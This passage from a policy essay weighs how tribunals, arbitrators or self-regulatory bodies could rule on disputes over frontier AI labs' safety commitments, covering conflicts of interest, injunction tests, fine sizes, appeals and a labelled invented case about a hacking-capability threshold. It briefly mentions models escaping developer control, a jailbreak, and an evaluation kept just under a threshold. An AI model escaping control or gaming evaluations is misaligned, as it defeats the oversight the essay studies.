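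A more serious worry is that officials could use examinations to favour or punish particular labs. ARI would limit this by tying enforcement to criteria in the statute and letting the system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. But the government would still make the final ruling on whether a lab met its obligations. A lab in dispute with an administration should be able to have that ruling reviewed by someone the administration cannot dismiss.

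ARI is right to separate liability from licensing. It accepts some legal protection for verifiers while government examiners check the same things, but wants that protection to shrink as private verifiers take over the main work.

### Rules for terms, money and conflicts

The following rules would suit either a government body or a tribunal that labs set up by contract. The exact time periods they set are debatable.

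| | Evaluators | Adjudicators |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Assigned by lot from those qualified in the subject | Named by an outside body, then assigned to cases by lot |
| Term | Two or three years at one lab, then a move to another | One term of six years, with no reappointment |
| Pay | A fee set in advance that covers the real cost of the tests | A salary that does not depend on the number of cases |
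| Later work for a lab | None for a year at any lab they examined | None for two years at any lab under the scheme |
| Shares in a lab, its parent or a competitor | None | None |

Adjudicators who serve a single long term don't need to please anyone to be reappointed, and the body should be able to dismiss them early only for misconduct or incapacity. Paying them a salary also avoids the incentive that FINRA's arbitrators have to please parties who appear in many cases. Terms should end in different years so that no single government or council replaces the whole panel.

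All the money should come from a pool. Each lab would pay a levy based on its spending on AI development, whether or not anyone had complained about the lab. A 0.1% levy on six labs that each spent $10 billion over three years, the minimum for the FRONTIER Act's top category, would raise about $20 million a year. In a voluntary scheme, the labs should commit the money several years in advance, so that no lab can cut it off after an unwelcome ruling.

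The limits on later work also need funding. Labs pay far more than a nonprofit or a government can, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at one may soften a report even without an offer. The ban on later work should cover consulting as well as jobs, but a long ban would discourage the few qualified people from serving. The pool could pay part of their salary while the ban lasts.

Everyone involved should publish their financial interests before taking a case, including stock options, loans, bets against a lab's shares, and the holdings of a spouse. The FRONTIER Act bars a compliance auditor and a lab from having a financial interest in each other, but it requires only a report on conflicts among the auditor's staff. That gap is worth closing, because a staff member's shares in a lab can be worth more to them than their employer's contract with it. Evaluation organisations should also disclose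 free computing credits from labs and large donations from people who own lab shares.

A ban on all indirect holdings would exclude almost anyone with a pension, since ordinary index funds hold shares in Google and Nvidia. American federal judges follow a workable rule. They must step aside from a case if they own even one share in a party, but shares held through a mutual fund do not count unless they help manage the fund.

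An adjudicator should have to leave a case for any of these reasons:

- a financial interest in a party or a direct competitor
- work for either within the past three years
- a part in writing the disputed commitment or investigating the alleged breach
- talks about a future job with a party
- a public statement about who should win

General opinions about AI risk should not disqualify anyone, or each side could remove nearly everyone who has studied the subject. Evaluators need a looser rule on past employment, or too few would qualify. A former employee could examine their old lab after a year away, but never a system or policy they had worked on.

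If someone challenges a decision-maker's independence, a separate officer should rule on the challenge within a few days and publish the reasons. Both sides could agree to overlook an old consulting job once they knew about it, but not a current shareholding, because the public also relies on the ruling and cannot object.

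## Fixing deadlines, penalties and appeals

Even well-chosen adjudicators can rule too late to matter. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex became public on 10 February 2026, five days after the release. A tribunal that took as long as the credit market took to get an outside ruling on Ardagh would have ruled on 20 April, and a construction board that used its full 84 days would have ruled on 5 May. Either would be quick for a court, but OpenAI's staff could have used the model for more than two months without the disputed safeguards. If the case had lasted until September, OpenAI would already have released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

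Labs also use models internally before they release them. The Codex dispute was about internal use, and outsiders had no basis for a complaint until OpenAI published the system card. A lab should therefore have to notify the adjudicator when it starts training a frontier model and again when its staff start using it.

### When to rule

| Timing | What a ruling can prevent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
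| Before release | Any harm from the release | Every model waits, including those nobody objects to |
| Provisionally within days, then finally after a full hearing | Most of the harm during the hearing | The first ruling rests on incomplete evidence |
| Only after a full hearing | Later breaches, if the penalty is large enough | The harm may be done and the model replaced |

A check before release can be quick. In the United States, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information, which happens in roughly 2% of cases and extends the wait. To block the deal, officials normally have to persuade a judge. A lab could likewise file its test results and a list of the promises it has kept, then release the model after a fixed period unless someone raised a substantial objection.

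The US government already has a window of this kind. Since August, labs have been able to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release (Masnick, 2026). But as of October, the administration had not published the rules, and it was unclear even which models they covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Unless the rules are public, labs cannot plan around them and critics cannot tell whether the government followed them.

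The best way to handle disputes about commitments is a short check of the paperwork before release and a provisional ruling on anything contested. A full hearing can then settle penalties and accusations of dishonesty.

### How courts and emergency arbitrators act early

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. American federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. An order issued without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it or the other side agrees to more time. A preliminary injunction comes after a hearing and can last until the case ends.

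In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training to protect whales. The Supreme Court ruled for the Navy and set out what an applicant for a preliminary injunction must show:

- It is likely to win the case.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favours it.
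- The order is in the public interest.

Arbitration has a similar procedure for use before a full panel exists. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce tries to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, who then has five days to decide. The order lapses if the applicant doesn't begin a full arbitration within 30 days, and the full panel can change it. Under a widely copied United Nations model law, arbitrators ask whether the applicant has a "reasonable possibility" of winning, which is easier to show than likely success. They also ask whether money could repair the harm the applicant would suffer without the order, and whether that harm substantially outweighs the harm the order would do to the other side.

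The difference between "likely" and "reasonable possibility" would decide many AI cases. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner proposed a formula that weighs the two possible mistakes, much like the cut-off for capability thresholds. The court grants the order if

P × (harm to the applicant without the order) > (1 − P) × (harm to the other side from the order)

where P is the applicant's chance of winning the full case. Suppose a complainant has a 30% chance of proving that a required biological safeguard is missing. If the complainant is right, a month without the safeguard does an expected $1 billion of harm to the public. If the lab is right, a month's hold costs it $200 million. The left side is 0.3 × $1 billion, or $300 million, and the right side is 0.7 × $200 million, or $140 million, so the adjudicator should order the hold. A judge who insisted that the complainant would probably win would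 allow the release.

An AI tribunal should use the weighing test, because the harm it guards against falls mostly on people outside the case. The tribunal should still require some evidence of a breach, or a complainant could stop any release by describing a large enough disaster. Courts usually make a private applicant post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the order proves mistaken. No watchdog could post a $200 million bond, but a short time limit on the order, such as 30 days with one renewal, would protect labs without pricing out complainants.

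A provisional ruling can also turn out to be wrong. Just after the team figure skating event at the 2022 Winter Olympics, a laboratory reported that 15-year-old Kamila Valieva of Russia had failed a drug test taken in December. Arbitrators from the Court of Arbitration for Sport let her compete in the individual event, partly because missing it would have harmed her irreparably and the late result was not her fault. Nearly two years later, another panel of the same court banned her for four years, backdated to the day of the test, and Russia lost the team gold. The Olympic organisers had postponed the medal ceremony, so nobody had to return a medal. An AI tribunal should choose the provisional measure that is easiest to undo, such as a filter, which a lab can switch off within a day if it proves unnecessary.

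### Amodei's waiting periods and blocking powers

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on capability. Two of them would provide time or authority to settle a dispute.

The first is a waiting period, during which a lab could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. It would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

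| Dispute | Likely time needed | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 60 to 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record exists, such as Astra's loss-of-control tier | A few days | Yes | Yes |
| What a phrase means, such as OpenAI's condition for misalignment safeguards | About four weeks, as with Ardagh's outside reviewers | No | Yes |
| Whether a model crossed a threshold, if the tests are done and experts have access | Perhaps six to twelve weeks | No | Probably |
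| Whether staff hid evidence | A year or more | No | No |

The last two estimates are rough, because nobody has yet held such a hearing about an AI model.

The waiting period covers only one use of a model. A lab could still sell the model to the public on the first day, so the wait would not delay the release of a model that lacked a biological safeguard. It would help most with disputes about automated research, such as whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold that METR found hard to judge. The parties could also argue about which models have "significantly greater capabilities" and therefore have to wait. The law would need a test for that, or someone with the power to decide it on the first day.

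Critics think the wait is too short to slow AI much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that a 60-day wait for every new AI model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. They explain that the delay is small because research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. This gives an adjudicator a reason to be less afraid of ordering a pause in research use, since the pause would set the lab back by much less than two months.

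Amodei also proposes letting the government block a model's release, as well as its internal training and use, when it poses "an unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgment calls whatever the process, because the science of risk assessment is immature. Since the test is whether the risk is acceptable, a lab might face a block even if it kept every promise, and would not face one for a breach that created no unacceptable risk. A statute could cover both unacceptable risk and noncompliance by also barring release while a legally required safeguard is missing.

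OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own call for limits on the same day. Parekh points out that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement.

### Who should be able to stop a model?

A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked in October. It was much narrower than Amodei's November outline. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge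 in Washington to suspend the model.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the lab, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), Encode's Nathan Calvin objects that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Calvin is right that this is lopsided, since courts normally weigh both harms when deciding on injunctions. The word "imminent" would cause more trouble in practice, because a model can lack a required safeguard for months before anyone misuses it, and until then the department might have no case. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address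 some of the other complaints.

But Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June 2026 it shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after releasing them, because the Trump administration had imposed export controls over a jailbreak. Masnick reports that Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. Officials settled the matter with Anthropic's executives in what Politico, quoted in Bot Mutiny, called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". A statute could let an agency impose a hold of about ten days on its own authority, with written reasons, and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The agency could then act as fast as officials did in June, and the lab would get a hearing before the hold became expensive.

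### What should happen to a lab that broke a promise?

| Consequence | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Published finding | Every breach, including trivial ones |
| Corrective plan with dates | A failed procedure, such as late tests or missing risk tiers |
| Restored safeguard | A protection the lab removed or never installed |
| Fine | A careless or deliberate breach, especially one that made money |
| Delayed release | A missing safeguard on a model that is not yet out |
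| Withdrawal | A serious danger that the lab cannot fix quickly while the model is in use |

The adjudicator can combine these measures. If it had found against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, it could have published the finding and ordered the company to limit internal use until the misalignment safeguards were in place. Customers could have kept using the model as before. Withdrawing a model is the most disruptive measure, because businesses build products on particular models. Except in an emergency, the adjudicator should give users time to switch to an older model.

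A corrective plan needs a deadline and someone to check the work, or it becomes another promise. The adjudicator should name an evaluator to confirm each step, and should decide in advance what will happen if the lab misses one.

### How large must a fine be?

Let q be the chance that a lab which breaks a promise is caught and fined, F the fine, and G what the lab gains from the breach. A fine deters a lab that cares only about money if

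q × F > G

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. That is about $185 million a day. Suppose a lab of this size skips a safeguard to release a model two weeks early, and the model raises the lab's revenue by 5% during those weeks. The extra revenue is 14 × $185 million × 5%, or about $129 million. If half of that goes to computing and other costs, the gain G is about $65 million.

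The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on severity and caps it at $1 million per violation. If the chance of a penalty is one in five, the lab's expected fine is at most $200,000. Even if the lab were certain to pay the full $1 million, it would earn that back in about five hours of early sales. To deter the breach with a one-in-five chance of a penalty, the fine would have to exceed $65 million / 0.2, or $325 million. The attorney general could reach that sum only by proving hundreds of separate violations.

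The 5% and the one in five are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred for $1 million to be enough. SB 53 may still influence labs through bad publicity, investors' questions and the cost of a lawsuit. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that bank examiners, the model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

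The European maximum fine can be less than the gain when a lab is growing quickly, because the AI Act sets it at 3% of revenue in the previous financial year. If that year had four quarters at $17 billion, revenue would be $68 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion. With a one-in-five chance of being fined, the expected fine would be $400 million, which is more than the gain. But Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that level would allow a fine of about $170 million, and the expected fine would be $34 million, which is less than the gain.

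A penalty measured in time avoids this problem, because its cost grows with the lab's revenue. A lab that gained two weeks could have to delay its next comparable release by ten weeks (two weeks divided by one in five). Ten weeks is a long time in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Customers would also have to wait for a model that might be safe.

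Penalties can be smaller when breaches are more likely to be caught. If automatic filing of test plans and results raised the chance of a penalty from 20% to 80%, the necessary fine would fall from $325 million to about $81 million, and the necessary delay from ten weeks to two and a half.

Large fines also encourage labs to hide their mistakes, so a lab that reports its own breach should pay less. The reduced fine should still exceed what the lab gained from the breach. With a fine of $500 million and a one in five chance of discovery, staying silent costs an expected $100 million. A fine of $80 million for labs that confess would be less than that, but more than the $65 million gain. An honest mistake that earned the lab nothing, such as Anthropic's three-day delay, should need only a published finding.

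### Appeals

Both sides should be able to appeal, unlike at the SEC, where only the accused can challenge a FINRA decision.

| What the appeal is about | How closely to review it | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Overturn only for a clear mistake or important new evidence | The findings stand, with a public note that they are under appeal |
| The meaning of a commitment | Decide afresh | The first reading applies |
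| A safeguard or a short delay | Ask whether it fits the breach | It stays in force |
| A fine | Ask whether it fits the breach | The lab pays it into a neutral account |
| Withdrawal or expulsion | Decide afresh, within days | It waits for review, unless the danger is immediate |

The first panel heard the witnesses and worked with the technical experts, so a second panel reading the transcript is unlikely to judge the facts better. The second panel can interpret a disputed phrase just as well, and its interpretation will affect other cases. Keeping safeguards in force during an appeal follows the rule in construction disputes that the loser complies first and argues later. The *Alpine* ruling is a reason to treat expulsion differently, since an expelled company may not survive long enough to win its appeal.

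Appeals should go to three people from a separate roster who had no part in the first ruling. A private scheme has to provide its own appeals, since American courts won't correct an arbitrator's ordinary mistakes. The American Arbitration Association has offered such an appeal since 2013, for parties who agree to it. Its appeal panels look for serious legal errors and clearly mistaken facts, and the association expects the process to take about three months. An AI tribunal should aim for 30 days when a safeguard or a release is at stake. The appeal panel should also set the final penalty itself rather than send the case back. John Saad's case took so long partly because the appeals court kept sending it back. In a statutory scheme, either side could then go to a federal appeals court.

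A lab may replace the disputed model before an appeal is heard, then argue that the case no longer matters. American courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the dispute is "capable of repetition, yet evading review". An AI tribunal should do the same, since the lab's next model will probably fall under the same promise.

### Published rulings as a guide

A ruling should quote the commitment and identify the version quoted, then set out the facts, how the panel interpreted the commitment and what standard of proof it applied. It should include any dissent and describe what the panel withheld. Months later, the tribunal should report publicly on whether the lab carried out the order.

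California will publish much less about safety incidents. From 2027, a state office will publish only an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents that labs report (McGuireWoods, 2025). The totals may show that incidents are becoming more common, but they will not help a lab work out what its own promises require.

Published rulings can make later ones more consistent even if they aren't binding. Panels appointed by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, hear trademark owners' claims to .com addresses and are free to disagree with earlier panels. But the organisation publishes the decisions and a guide to the view most panels take on common questions, so a panelist who departs from that view knows what needs explaining. An AI tribunal could require later panels to follow a published interpretation or explain why they rejected it.

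Rulings on what shared terms mean, such as when internal use becomes "large-scale" or when a lab has ruled out that a model has crossed a threshold, would carry over most easily from one lab's framework to another's. Panels must also be free to abandon an early ruling on a technical question once the technology has changed.

### Will labs promise less?

If a scheme punishes only broken promises, and every clear commitment exposes a lab to a $325 million fine, the lab's lawyers will advise making fewer commitments. Labs have already moved promises out of the documents that California can enforce. The most careful lab could also face the most cases, since a lab that makes no promises cannot break any.

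Legal minimum standards reduce this risk, because a lab cannot remove a duty set by law. Amodei's proposals on risk assessment and outside testing would apply to a frontier lab whatever its own framework contained. He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can pass stricter rules on most matters, and he argues that obeying federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering a legal duty of care for AI companies in September. Such a duty could apply even to a lab that had made no safety commitments.

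Someone must be able to raise the minimum requirements as models improve. Hashim objects that Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI without ever letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules under that draft.

Labs might also do only the legal minimum. Two rules would discourage this. First, fines and delays could apply mainly to breaches of that minimum. A lab that broke a more ambitious promise of its own would usually face only a published finding and an order to correct the problem, unless it had lied. Second, a lab that wanted to weaken a promise would have to announce the change before it started training the first model it would apply to, so that it could not drop a safeguard after seeing that a finished model needed it.

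## One dispute taken through three forums

Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle a dispute over a lab's framework before a model ships, so there is no real case to follow from complaint to ruling. The dispute in this section is invented, as are all numbers in it without a named source.

### The invented dispute

A lab's framework requires a stronger misuse filter before the lab releases any model that can complete at least 50% of hacking tasks of a certain kind. The lab tests a new model on 20 of these tasks, and the model completes 8. The lab announces that it will release the model in 30 days with its ordinary filter.

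An evaluator working inside the lab has run the same 20 tasks and counted 13 passes. It complains that the lab stopped each attempt too early to see the model's full ability. The lab answers that few attackers would pay for such long attempts, and that the evaluator's prompts contained hints.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The lab publishes its result and the evaluator complains |
| Planned release | Day 30 |
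| Limit on each attempt | 2 million tokens in the lab's test, 20 million in the evaluator's |
| Time to install the stronger filter | 10 days |
| Cost of the filter to the lab | $20 million a month |
| Expected harm without the filter, if the model is over the threshold | $180 million a month |
| Result if a neutral team tests the model properly on 20 new tasks | 12 passes |
| Belief before any test | Every success rate is equally likely |

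As before, 8 passes leave a 19% chance that the model's true success rate is above 50%. On the evaluator's result alone, the chance is 90.5%. An adjudicator who is unsure which test was fair can combine the two. If w is the probability that the evaluator's test was the fair one, the chance that the model crossed the threshold is

w × 90.5% + (1 − w) × 19%

This exceeds 50% once w is above about 43%. The evaluator can therefore win under a "more likely than not" standard even if the adjudicator slightly prefers the lab's test. If the framework had set a 10% cut-off, the lab would have lost on its own result of 8 passes, and the argument about token limits would not have mattered. But this framework, like most real ones, sets no standard of proof, so each forum applies its own.

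### Before an SRO panel

Suppose the labs belong to a self-regulatory organization that copies FINRA's procedure for urgent cases, in which a panel can order a firm to stop a violation before the full disciplinary hearing. FINRA's *9830. Hearing* and *9840. Issuance of Order by Hearing Panel* supply most of its time limits.

| Day | Step | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends its results to the SRO | Assumed |
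| 4 | The SRO's enforcement staff serve a notice on the lab | Assumed |
| 12 | Both sides learn the hearing date | At least 7 days before the hearing |
| 19 | Hearing | Within 15 days of the notice |
| 20 | The panel receives the transcript | Assumed |
| 30 | Written ruling | Within 10 days of the transcript |

Only the enforcement staff can bring the case, so the evaluator is a witness. A hearing officer employed by the SRO presides over a panel that includes two retired employees of other labs. They read both test reports and the full logs, and hear sworn testimony. The logs show that all five extra passes came after the two-millionth token, but the panel finds that one or two of the evaluator's prompts were generous. The panel puts w at 70%, which makes the chance of a crossing 69%.

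To get a temporary order, FINRA's staff must show that they are likely to win the full case and that significant harm is likely before it ends. They once had to prove that the violation had more likely than not occurred, but FINRA decided that this standard was too high for a temporary order, according to a rule filing published by the SEC. The AI panel finds that the case meets both parts of the newer test and orders the lab to install the stronger filter before release. The order lasts until the full hearing, perhaps six months later, when the staff must prove the case under the ordinary standard.

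The ruling comes on the day of the release. If the staff had taken five days to file instead of four, the ruling would have come after the model was public. A lab that waited for the ruling before starting work on the filter would have to postpone its release to day 40.

The lab can ask the panel to lift the order, and after the full hearing it can appeal to an appeals council and then to the supervising agency. FINRA's *National Adjudicatory Council* explains that FINRA does not actively enforce a sanction during an appeal, though an SEC notice makes an exception for permanent cease-and-desist orders. An AI SRO should extend that exception to safeguards. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that after the *Alpine* ruling, FINRA filed a rule change allowing its adjudicators to give a firm time to seek a stay from the SEC before certain sanctions take effect. A five-day grace period here would let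 the lab release the model on day 30 without having to obey until day 35.

### Before arbitrators

Now suppose the lab has signed a standing offer to arbitrate, with an exception that lets evaluators use confidential results in a complaint. Other labs, employees, evaluators and recognised watchdogs may file. The emergency stage follows the Stockholm time limits, and the later dates are assumptions.

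| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator files its complaint |
| 1 | An outside body appoints an emergency arbitrator |
| 6 | Emergency order |
| 16 | The lab finishes installing the filter |
| 25 | Three arbitrators, drawn by lot, take over |
| 30 | The lab releases the model with the stronger filter |
| 55 | Experts for both sides finish a joint test on 20 new tasks |
| 60 to 62 | Hearing |
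| 75 | Award |
| 105 | Ruling on any appeal |

The emergency arbitrator has only the two written reports and a video call with each side. Without the logs, she puts w at 50%, so the chance of a crossing is about 55%. She asks whether the evaluator has a reasonable possibility of winning and which mistake would be worse. The expected cost of a month without the filter is 0.55 × $180 million, or $99 million, and that of an unnecessary filter is 0.45 × $20 million, or $9 million. She orders the filter. She would have ordered it even if she had believed the lab's test completely, because the expected costs would then be 0.19 × $180 million, or about $34 million, without the filter and 0.81 × $20 million, or about $16 million, with it.

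The full panel consists of a retired judge and two lawyers, and technical experts advise it in public. It sees the logs and the result of the joint test, in which the model passed 12 of the 20 new tasks. If the panel accepts the evaluator's run as well, the model has passed 25 of 40, and the chance of a crossing is about 94%. The panel applies the "more likely than not" standard and keeps the filter in place until the lab has better evidence. It imposes no fine, because the lab obeyed the emergency order and never released the model without the filter.

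A second panel of three can hear an appeal, but by the time it rules, on day 105, the lab may have a newer model. The order on day 6 therefore mattered more to the public than the award did, even though one person issued it after seeing half the evidence.

### Under an official with a right of challenge

In the officiating system, everyone agrees on the test before the lab runs it. The protocol fixes the kind of task, the scoring and a pass mark of 10 out of 20. It also requires testers to keep raising the token limit until the score stops improving. Nobody calculates a probability. All the dates here are assumed.

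| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The lab's results go to the duty official automatically |
| 1 | The official counts 8 passes and allows release with the ordinary filter |
| 2 | The evaluator challenges the ruling |
| 3 | A reviewer from another organisation receives a saved copy of the model |
| 3 to 7 | The reviewer runs 20 new tasks under the protocol |
| 8 | The reviewer counts 12 passes and overturns the ruling |
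| 13 | A second reviewer rules on the lab's appeal |
| 18 | The lab finishes installing the filter |
| 30 | The lab releases the model with the stronger filter |
| 180 | A tribunal rules on the lab's conduct |

The official is one person, drawn by lot from a list of evaluators, who sees only the score sheet and so missed the low token limit. The reviewer gets the model itself and the logs. The lab or a recognised outsider may challenge a ruling. Each has two challenges a year and, as in baseball, keeps a challenge that succeeds. If the reviewer had also counted 8 passes, the official's ruling would have stood and the evaluator would have lost one of its challenges.

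On appeal, the lab may argue only that the reviewer broke the protocol. The tribunal of three then has months to find out why the lab stopped at 2 million tokens. If an engineer copied an old setting, the mistake deserves a correction, but if managers chose the limit to keep the score under 10, the lab deserves a large fine.

Luck affects a simple count too much. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score 9 or less on 20 tasks about 13% of the time, and so escape the filter. With 100 tasks and a pass mark of 50, it would escape less than 2% of the time. A fixed threshold also allows a lab to stay just below it. According to Gallagher, after one xAI model exceeded the company's 50% limit on lying, the next scored 49%.

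### If the lab refuses access

Suppose on day 1 the lab cuts off the evaluator and refuses to give anyone its logs or a copy of the model. This defeats the officiating system, because the reviewer has nothing to test and the day-1 ruling stands. The remedy is to treat refusal as a forfeit and require the filter until the lab cooperates.

The SRO has stronger powers, but they work slowly. Under FINRA's *9552. Failure to Provide Information or Keep Information Current*, a firm that withholds information faces suspension 21 days after a written notice, and is automatically expelled if it does not ask for the suspension to end within three months of the notice. If the SRO's staff sent a notice on day 7, the suspension would start on day 28. But requesting a hearing postpones the suspension, so the lab could reach its release date first. Skipping the hearing on the filter would be riskier, since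 a FINRA panel may then treat the allegations as admitted.

Arbitration works best here because the emergency arbitrator can rule on the evaluator's 13 passes and assume that the missing logs would have counted against the lab. This is possible only because the evaluator finished its test before losing access. A watchdog with only a suspicion would probably lose in all three forums.

### If the wording is ambiguous

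Suppose the framework covers a model that can complete half the tasks "under realistic conditions". The lab takes this to mean with the 2 million tokens a typical customer would buy, while the evaluator takes it to mean with as many tokens as a determined criminal would pay for. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that real frameworks leave labs similar discretion at key decision points.

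The officiating system fails again, because a reviewer can count passes at either limit but has no authority to choose between the limits and no training in reading contracts. The reviewer would probably report 8 passes on one reading and 12 or 13 on the other, without ruling on which reading applies.

An SRO panel could choose a reading, and the SRO could then write a clearer rule for all its members. But its temporary order is poorly suited to settling the meaning. FINRA's version can only tell a firm to stop violating a specific rule and to prevent further harm to investors, and it must describe in reasonable detail what the firm has to do. The lab would argue that it cannot be violating a rule whose meaning nobody had settled. Arbitrators routinely interpret disputed phrases, and they could interpret this one against the lab that wrote it. They could settle the meaning within a few weeks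 and leave the measurement to the experts.

### If the lab is not a member

A lab that has signed nothing can ignore an arbitrator, a referee or a private SRO. The evaluator could still publish its 13 passes if its contract allowed, but nobody could order the filter. Of the bodies considered here, only an SRO that labs must join by law could rule on the dispute.

Existing law applies regardless of membership. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations, with stricter duties for those with large revenues (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The attorney general could sue such a lab for breaking its published framework, though a judgment within 30 days is very unlikely. The White House accord would add little, even if the lab had signed it. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding"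 (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### If the experts have worked for the lab

The SRO does worst here because its procedure favours people from the industry. FINRA's *9820. Appointment of Hearing Officer and Hearing Panel* requires both panelists in an urgent case to work for a member firm or to have retired from one. An SRO for AI would have only half a dozen labs to draw from, so a panelist would likely have a link to the accused lab.

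Either side has five days to ask for a panelist's removal, and a new hearing must follow within five days of a replacement's appointment. If finding the replacement took until day 18, the hearing could fall on day 23 and the ruling on day 34, four days after the release, so the evaluator's supporters would have to either accept a biased panel or risk a late ruling.

In arbitration, if one arbitrator had concealed consulting work for the lab, a court could later set the award aside for evident partiality, and the case would have to start again. An expert adviser with the same history would do less damage, since the other side's expert could challenge the advice in public.

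A biased reviewer can do less to help the lab under the officiating system, because anyone with the saved model can repeat the count. Past employment could still influence which tasks the reviewer picked or whether a doubtful attempt counted as a pass. Drawing the tasks at random and having a second person score the attempts would remove most of that influence.

Finding people without such links is becoming harder. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That money should help train many new experts, but a panel judging Anthropic could not comfortably use the ones at Accenture.

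### The three forums compared

The ratings below assume the versions used in this dispute, with the SRO created by statute.

| | SRO panel | Arbitration | Officiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak, because labs fund it and their former staff sit on it | Good, because an outside body draws the arbitrators by lot | Good, because the official has little discretion and others can repeat the test |
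| Expertise | Strong, because two of the three judges know the industry | Mixed, because lawyers read promises well but need experts to explain tests | Narrow, because reviewers can measure a model but not interpret a promise |
| Speed | Slow, because notice, hearing and transcript use up all 30 days | Fast at first, because one person can issue an order on day 6, but the award takes until day 75 | Fast, because a new test settles the matter by day 8 |
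| Access | Strong but slow, because it can suspend a lab for refusing records, after a hearing | Moderate, because it can hold a refusal against the lab but needs a court to compel anything | Weak, because it gets only the files that the protocol lists |
| Power to bind | Strong, because a lab cannot leave | Moderate, because courts enforce awards, but only against labs that signed | Weak, because a lab that rejects a ruling can keep selling |
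| Openness | Moderate, because it can publish rulings, but its staff can drop a complaint in private | Poor by default, because the contract has to require publication | Good, because the protocol and the score are short and easy to publish |
| Cost | High even in a quiet year, because it needs permanent staff | Low until a dispute, then high, because each side pays lawyers and experts | Moderate, because reviewers must be on call and each new test uses computing power |

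### A combined design

Each forum is best at a different part of the dispute, so a sensible design would split the work between them. The design needs a statute, because nothing else can bind a lab that declines to join. The statute could cover every developer above SB 53's computing threshold and let an agency delay a release for ten days without a judge's approval.

An outside standards body would write the test protocols and pass marks. Gallagher cites a precedent in accounting, where a nonprofit board overseen by the SEC writes the rules that companies' auditors apply. Labs could promise more than the common minimum but could not redefine it.

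Embedded evaluators would collect the facts. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, gives a good template for their reports, which should cover:

- what the test was meant to measure, and for what uses of the model
- the method
- the model and its settings
- the uncertainty and other limits on the result
- any conflicts of interest

In the invented dispute, the third item would have revealed the 2 million tokens on day 0.

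A duty official would then apply the pass mark, and any challenge would lead to a new test within a week. If the parties disagreed about what a promise meant, three arbitrators drawn by lot would choose between the two readings within 12 business days, the limit for outside reviewers in the credit market. The stronger safeguard would apply while either dispute was open, and would stay in force if anyone missed a deadline, so that nobody could win by stalling. A separate tribunal, with a self-regulatory organization's power to demand records, would later handle dishonesty and penalties.

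The lab would have its test result on day 8. If it then argued about "realistic conditions", the arbitrators would rule by about day 26. The filter would be ready by day 18, and the release could go ahead on day 30 without delay, though the lab would end up with a filter it may not have wanted.

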